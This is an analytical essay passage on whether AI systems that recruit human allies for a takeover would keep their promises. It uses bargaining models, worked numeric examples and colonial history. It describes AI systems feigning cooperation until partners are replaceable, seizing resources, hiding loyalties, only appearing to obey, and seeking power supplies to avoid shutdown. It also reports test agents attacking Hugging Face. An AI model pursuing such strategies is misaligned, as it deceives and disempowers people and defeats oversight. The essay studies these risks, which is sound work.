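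Some competing AI developers have called for restraint. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, published an essay called *We Must Pace the Frontier*. According to the news agency ANI, he asked for outside evaluators inside AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and cooperation among governments. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, agreed that the pace needed managing and promised to match Anthropic's commitment to admit evaluators. Each company would gain from a lead over the other, so even this partial agreement is some evidence that rivals can cooperate. But public promises are easy to make, and the companies could abandon them if one pulled ahead.

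Later that month, after the American and Chinese presidents met, the United States announced a channel with China for reporting AI incidents and a regular dialogue on advanced AI (Axios, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*). Shulman argues that an AI system's offer is attractive because the great powers distrust each other. A channel through which each side could report such an offer, and believe the other's report, would make the offer less attractive.

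The channel would do less to reassure countries outside it. North Korea was on Shulman's list of possible partners, and an agreement between the United States and China would leave it as far behind as before. It might fear, with some reason, that the two leaders in AI would decide its future between them, as the colonial powers did with countries that had no part in the negotiations. Solidarity among the strongest states could therefore make an AI system's offer more tempting to a weaker state, unless they gave that state protection and a share of the benefits.

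## Would AI systems keep their promises to human partners?

A state or faction that accepted an AI system's offer would help early and collect much of its reward later, when the system might be far stronger. Past junior partners took the same risk, and some of them lost their rewards within a few years. An AI system's promise would be more reliable if the system still needed its partners, if it would lose a lot by breaking its word, or if it cared about them.

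### A bargain with a side that is growing stronger

Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* starts from a standard model in political science, in which two sides bargain over resources worth 1 in total. A war would destroy a share d of the resources, and the winner would take the rest. A side with a chance p of winning can expect p × (1 − d) from fighting, and its opponent (1 − p) × (1 − d). If the chances are even and war destroys a fifth of the resources, each side can expect 0.4. Both would prefer any peaceful division that gave each more than 0.4, so they should be able to settle.

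People and AI systems may still fail to settle if they disagree about who would win a war. Goldstein thinks such disagreement is likely, because AI abilities are hard to measure and nobody has fought such a war. Even if the two sides agree on the odds, they can still fight if those odds are about to change. AI systems may grow stronger as developers add data and computing power, or as the systems learn to improve themselves, and new abilities sometimes appear suddenly. People would then have little reason to trust a bargain made before the systems grew stronger.

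Suppose the resources yield 1 a year for ten years, and a war would permanently cut this by a fifth. People and an AI system have even chances of winning today, so by fighting now people can expect 0.4 a year, or 4 in all. If they wait a year, their chance of winning falls to 10 percent. The system could then expect 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 a year from war, so it would leave people no more than 0.28. Even if it gave them everything in the first year, they would get at most 1 + 9 × 0.28 = 3.52, less than the 4 they can expect from fighting now. Sharing equally for ten years would give each side 5, which is better for both than war, but people could not rely on the system to keep sharing after the first year.

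In such a situation the declining side may attack first. Goldstein's examples include Israel's bombing of an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981. The rising side may expect such an attack and strike even earlier.

Some bargains would also shift power by themselves. An AI system would immediately become weaker if it agreed to an off-switch, and people would become weaker if they let it improve itself, even within limits. Goldstein expects compromise on both points to be unusually hard, because each concession would leave the side making it less able to enforce the rest of the deal.

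A junior partner faces this problem inside an alliance. The computers, workers or territory it provides help the AI system grow, and that growth makes it easier for the system to break its promise. As with the growing rival in the earlier example, a balance that is safe today may last only a few years.

Goldstein limits his argument to AI systems about as powerful as humanity. He says models of war do not apply to people who step on ant-hills, because the stronger side loses less from fighting as the gap in power widens. A human partner of a much stronger system would therefore have to rely on the system's own reasons for keeping its word.

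### When would keeping the promise pay?

Suppose a human partner's help is worth 10 a year to an AI system. The system gives less weight to later years, so it values all the future help at 100. The partner holds land and equipment worth 60, and seizing them would cost the system 20. By betraying the partner, the system would gain 60 − 20 = 40 but lose future help worth 100, so it keeps the bargain.

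If machines can do most of the partner's work, the partner's help is worth only 2 a year, or 20 in all. Seizing the partner's property would still gain the AI system 40, so it does better by breaking its promise.

| | Value of future help | Gain from seizure | Which pays more? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The system needs the partner's work | 100 | 60 − 20 = 40 | Keeping the bargain |
| Machines do most of the work | 20 | 60 − 20 = 40 | Betrayal |
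| Machines do most of the work, but seizure costs 45 | 20 | 60 − 45 = 15 | Keeping the bargain |

The system switches to seizure when the partner's help is worth less than 40 in total, or 4 a year, so it can turn on a partner that is still useful. The partner can protect itself by making seizure harder, as the last row shows, but seizure would probably get easier each year for a system that is growing stronger.

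The partner also learns little from being treated well at first. Suppose the system expects machines to replace most of the partner's work in two years. If it discounts each later year by about 10 percent, seizing everything today is worth 40, and never seizing anything is worth about 34. Taking two more years of help and then seizing everything is worth about 50, so the system would choose this and behave perfectly until then.

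In *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, Thompson (2025) gives a more hopeful version. He imagines an AI system that gives no weight to human welfare and wants zinc, which people produce. It can take everything at once, or tax people and leave them enough to keep producing. Taking everything yields S in the first year but only s in each later year, because people then have little reason or means to produce. Taxing yields T every year. The system prefers to tax if δ(S − s) ≥ S − T, where δ, the weight it gives to next year relative to this year, is between 0 and 1. Thompson expects AI systems to be patient because they do not die of old age, so their δ should be close to 1.

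This argument holds only if people produce more for the system when it spares them than it could get after robbing them. If S is 60, T is 10 and s is 2, the system taxes whenever δ is at least 0.86. But if machines could run the seized mines and bring in 10 a year without any people, s would equal T, and no δ below 1 would be high enough. Thompson replies that even a system better than people at everything might leave some work to them, because its own time would be better spent on harder problems. That would give human work some value, but it would not guarantee that the work was worth more than the land and energy people need to live.

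People who are kept for their work can still live badly. Thompson accepts that his system might enslave people, and argues that it would feed them, give them medical care and educate them if this raised their output. The neftenya lived off the labour of their gabbar and so had a similar interest in them, but still left them poor and unfree.

Thompson's last case comes closest to solving the problem of trust. If people produced only enough to live on, an AI system that wanted more zinc would find little to steal and might pay in advance for future output. A human partner could likewise insist on being paid first. This would work best with a reward the partner could use up, such as medicine, since a stronger system could take back money or land.

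### Institutions that no longer need people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) applies similar reasoning to whole societies. It argues that economies and governments serve people partly because they depend on them. Governments need citizens to work, pay taxes and serve as soldiers, which has given rulers reasons to educate them and extend their political rights.

AI could remove these reasons one at a time, even if no AI system planned to seize power. Companies that kept people in charge of every decision would lose business to companies that did not. Governments would adopt AI to keep up with other countries. A government funded by taxes on AI companies would lose less by ignoring its citizens, and one with automated police would have less to fear from protests. Kulveit and colleagues describe a milder outcome in which people remain rich but have little influence,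 and a worse one in which they cannot afford land, energy or food because AI systems can use those resources more profitably.

They compare this to states that live off oil revenue and so depend less on their citizens. The comparison only partly supports their argument. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and remains one. In Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, foreigners do most of the work, but citizens have far more rights and receive far more from the state. The need for foreigners' work has not protected them very well, since employers can send one worker home and hire another. A human partner of an AI system might be just as easy to replace, even while the system still needed some people.

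Many societies also support people who no longer work. Pensioners keep their income partly because they vote, and partly because younger people love them and expect to grow old themselves. These reasons might protect people for a long time while humans still control their governments. An expanding AI system that did not care about people would have none of these reasons to support them.

*Gradual Disempowerment* describes a process but does not claim to establish how fast it would go. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes such scenarios for assuming uninterrupted progress in AI. If progress stalled while people still did essential work, they would keep much of their bargaining power.

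### How much human work does AI development still need?

The best recent evidence comes from METR, a nonprofit that measures AI abilities, which studied Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff between August and October 2026. METR found that researchers there used AI models mainly as assistants rather than replacements, according to Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos*. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish says METR concluded that AI alone could not yet make the most important contributions to training models.

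But Anthropic's need for human work may be falling quickly. METR estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times), and attributed about four-fifths of the speed-up to using AI in research. Before the report was published, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, so outsiders have to trust METR's judgement more than usual.

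Anthropic also published figures that September, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. By its count, its model Claude "led" 26 percent of the company's AI research and development, as the technology site Engadget reported in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (2026). The figure had been below 1 percent in February. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, so the exact number deserves some caution.

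In March 2026 Anthropic's AI agents worked more hours than its employees for the first time. Yet according to Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?*, the agents spent around 80 percent of their session time waiting for human input. The company still needed people, but the delays gave it a strong reason to rely on them less.

These figures cover only the work of a leading AI company. People also make chips, build power stations and repair machines, and a system that betrayed all its human partners today would soon run short of electricity and parts. For now, an AI system would have good reason to keep at least some of its promises. That reason may not hold for a promise that has to last for decades.

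### The case that AI systems would compromise

Matthew Barnett, of the AI startup Mechanize, disagrees with the assumption that AI systems with different aims would attack people. He explained his view in April 2024 in a discussion of the forum post *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI*. Economists usually model firms, countries and strangers as pursuing entirely separate interests, yet these models seldom predict constant war, because fighting is costly and trade is often better for both sides. Barnett sees no reason why AI systems should be an exception, even if they are much more powerful than people.

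Barnett adds that trying to take over the world would be dangerous for an AI system, because the attempt could fail and the system might then be destroyed. The more allies it recruited, the greater the risk that one of them would expose the plan. A system that wanted resources could instead earn them lawfully. If AI abilities grew gradually, there might be a long period in which every system needed to cooperate with people and with other AI systems. Still, he has put the chance that AI with the wrong aims directly causes human extinction at about 5 percent, assuming that AI as important as the Industrial Revolution arrives this century.

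Barnett is right that different aims alone do not lead to war. Goldstein uses the same kind of model, and says in *Will AI and humanity go to war*, a forum introduction to his paper, that an exchange between Barnett and the writer Wei Dai partly inspired the paper. Goldstein and Barnett disagree about how often the model's conditions for peace would hold. Countries usually face rivals whose strength changes slowly, while an AI system might become much stronger within a year. Another participant in the 2024 discussion asked how people could know that a system would not dispossess them once it was more powerful. Barnett's remark that most people are not at war at any given time does not answer this question, because few of them live beside a neighbour gaining strength that fast.

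Even when the model predicts peace, the weaker side may get very little. Suppose an AI system has a 99 percent chance of winning a war that would destroy 1 percent of all resources. It can expect to get about 98 percent of the resources by fighting, so people could bargain for at most about 2 percent. That share might still provide a comfortable living if the economy grew enormously, but it could be too little at first. Even if everyone lived as close together as people do in Bangladesh, they would take up about 4 percent of the world's land, and farming now uses about a third of it.

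Goldstein proposes ways to make peace more likely. Governments could limit how fast AI abilities grow, so that the balance of power shifts less suddenly. They could also give AI systems property and contract rights, or a part in democratic politics, so that the systems would have more to lose from war. These measures would have to be in place while people could still enforce them.

### Reputation, concern for people and the cost of sparing them

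An AI system might keep its word to one partner to win others. In the earlier illustration, betraying a partner whose work machines can do gains the system 40 and loses it 20 in future help. If other partners then withdrew help worth 100, betrayal would leave the system worse off. This can protect each partner strongly when the system still needs many of them and they can see how it treats the others.

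An AI system has less reason to keep its promises if machines replace all its human partners' work at about the same time, because it then has no human help left to lose. Other AI systems might still be watching, but they could decide that a system that breaks its promises to people would still keep its promises to them. Similarly, European governments often took treaties with one another more seriously than treaties with African rulers. A conqueror can also betray some allies and still find new ones. Choctaws fought for Andrew Jackson after he had taken land from the Creeks who had been his allies.

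A system that cared about people would be safer for its partners than one that cooperated only for the benefits. Developers try to train this concern into their models, and one of the agents in the July 2026 incident refused to join an attack it considered malicious. If the concern was real and lasted as the system grew, it might keep its promises even to partners who could do nothing for it.

But a system that helped some people conquer others would give its partners a reason to doubt this. They would have to believe that it cared about them and not about its victims, or that it valued promises more than lives. Either is possible, since a system might, for example, have learned loyalty to particular users. But the partners would have no good way to check, because a system that did not care would have every reason to pretend to while it needed their help.

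Another hope is that AI systems would give up very little by sparing people. The Earth receives less than a billionth of the Sun's light, so a system able to build power stations throughout the solar system could leave the whole planet to its inhabitants and lose almost none of the available sunlight. Even slight concern for people, or for its own reputation, might be enough to make it do so.

This is a good argument about a system that has already spread beyond the Earth. Before then, a system would need the Earth's mines, factories and power to build anything in space, and leaving them to people could slow its growth. It might also harm people without wanting anything they own, for example by heating or polluting the planet. Thompson suggests that people could give such a system something in return for stopping, but they would need to have something it wanted. If the system did not care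 about people at all, even a very small disadvantage in sparing them would be a reason not to.

### Could people be independent conquerors instead?

Menelik and Japan's leaders commanded the armies that conquered the land, so they did not have to trust anyone's promise to share it. They acquired the same kinds of weapons that threatened them. Menelik bought rifles, and Japan bought warships and then learned to build its own. People who wanted to follow their example would need to control powerful AI systems themselves.

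Some of this would resemble an arms purchase. A country would need its own computers, electricity and copies of the models, and engineers who could repair and retrain them. If it only rented a foreign company's systems over the internet, the company could cut it off, much as France cut Samori's road to Freetown. Few countries could afford the most advanced systems, though several might build them together.

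Italy gave Menelik rifles on condition that he did not use them against Italians, but it had no way to enforce this once he had them. Unlike a rifle, an AI system could have aims of its own, and its maker might be able to train it to refuse orders to act against the maker, or to report them. A buyer that didn't detect this hidden loyalty could arm itself with systems that worked for someone else.

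The systems might also follow aims that neither the maker nor the buyer intended. Kulveit and colleagues write that AI officials would not build up power of their own, as human officials can, "if successfully controlled". If they are controlled, a ruler would have more control over them than Menelik had over Gobana, whose popularity he feared. If they are not, they are more like the Kwantung Army than Menelik's rifles. Japan created and paid for that army, which seized Manchuria in 1931 without the cabinet's approval.

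Testing whether an AI system obeys is harder than testing whether a rifle works, which buyers could do by firing it. Goldstein notes that AI systems can behave predictably in tests and then act in surprising ways in new conditions, and a war would create many new conditions. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during testing, though OpenAI did not intend them to. A ruler could try to control a system's electricity, as some commanders controlled the cartridges, but a capable system trying to stay running might look for another supply.

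Whether people could be independent conquerors depends mainly on whether their AI systems obey them. If the systems obey, their owners would not need to trust a machine's promise, though other people would have good reason to fear the owners. If the systems only appear to obey, the owners are junior partners without knowing it and have not bargained for a reward. A country with obedient systems could also use them to defend itself without conquering anyone, as Ishibashi thought Japan could defend itself without colonies.
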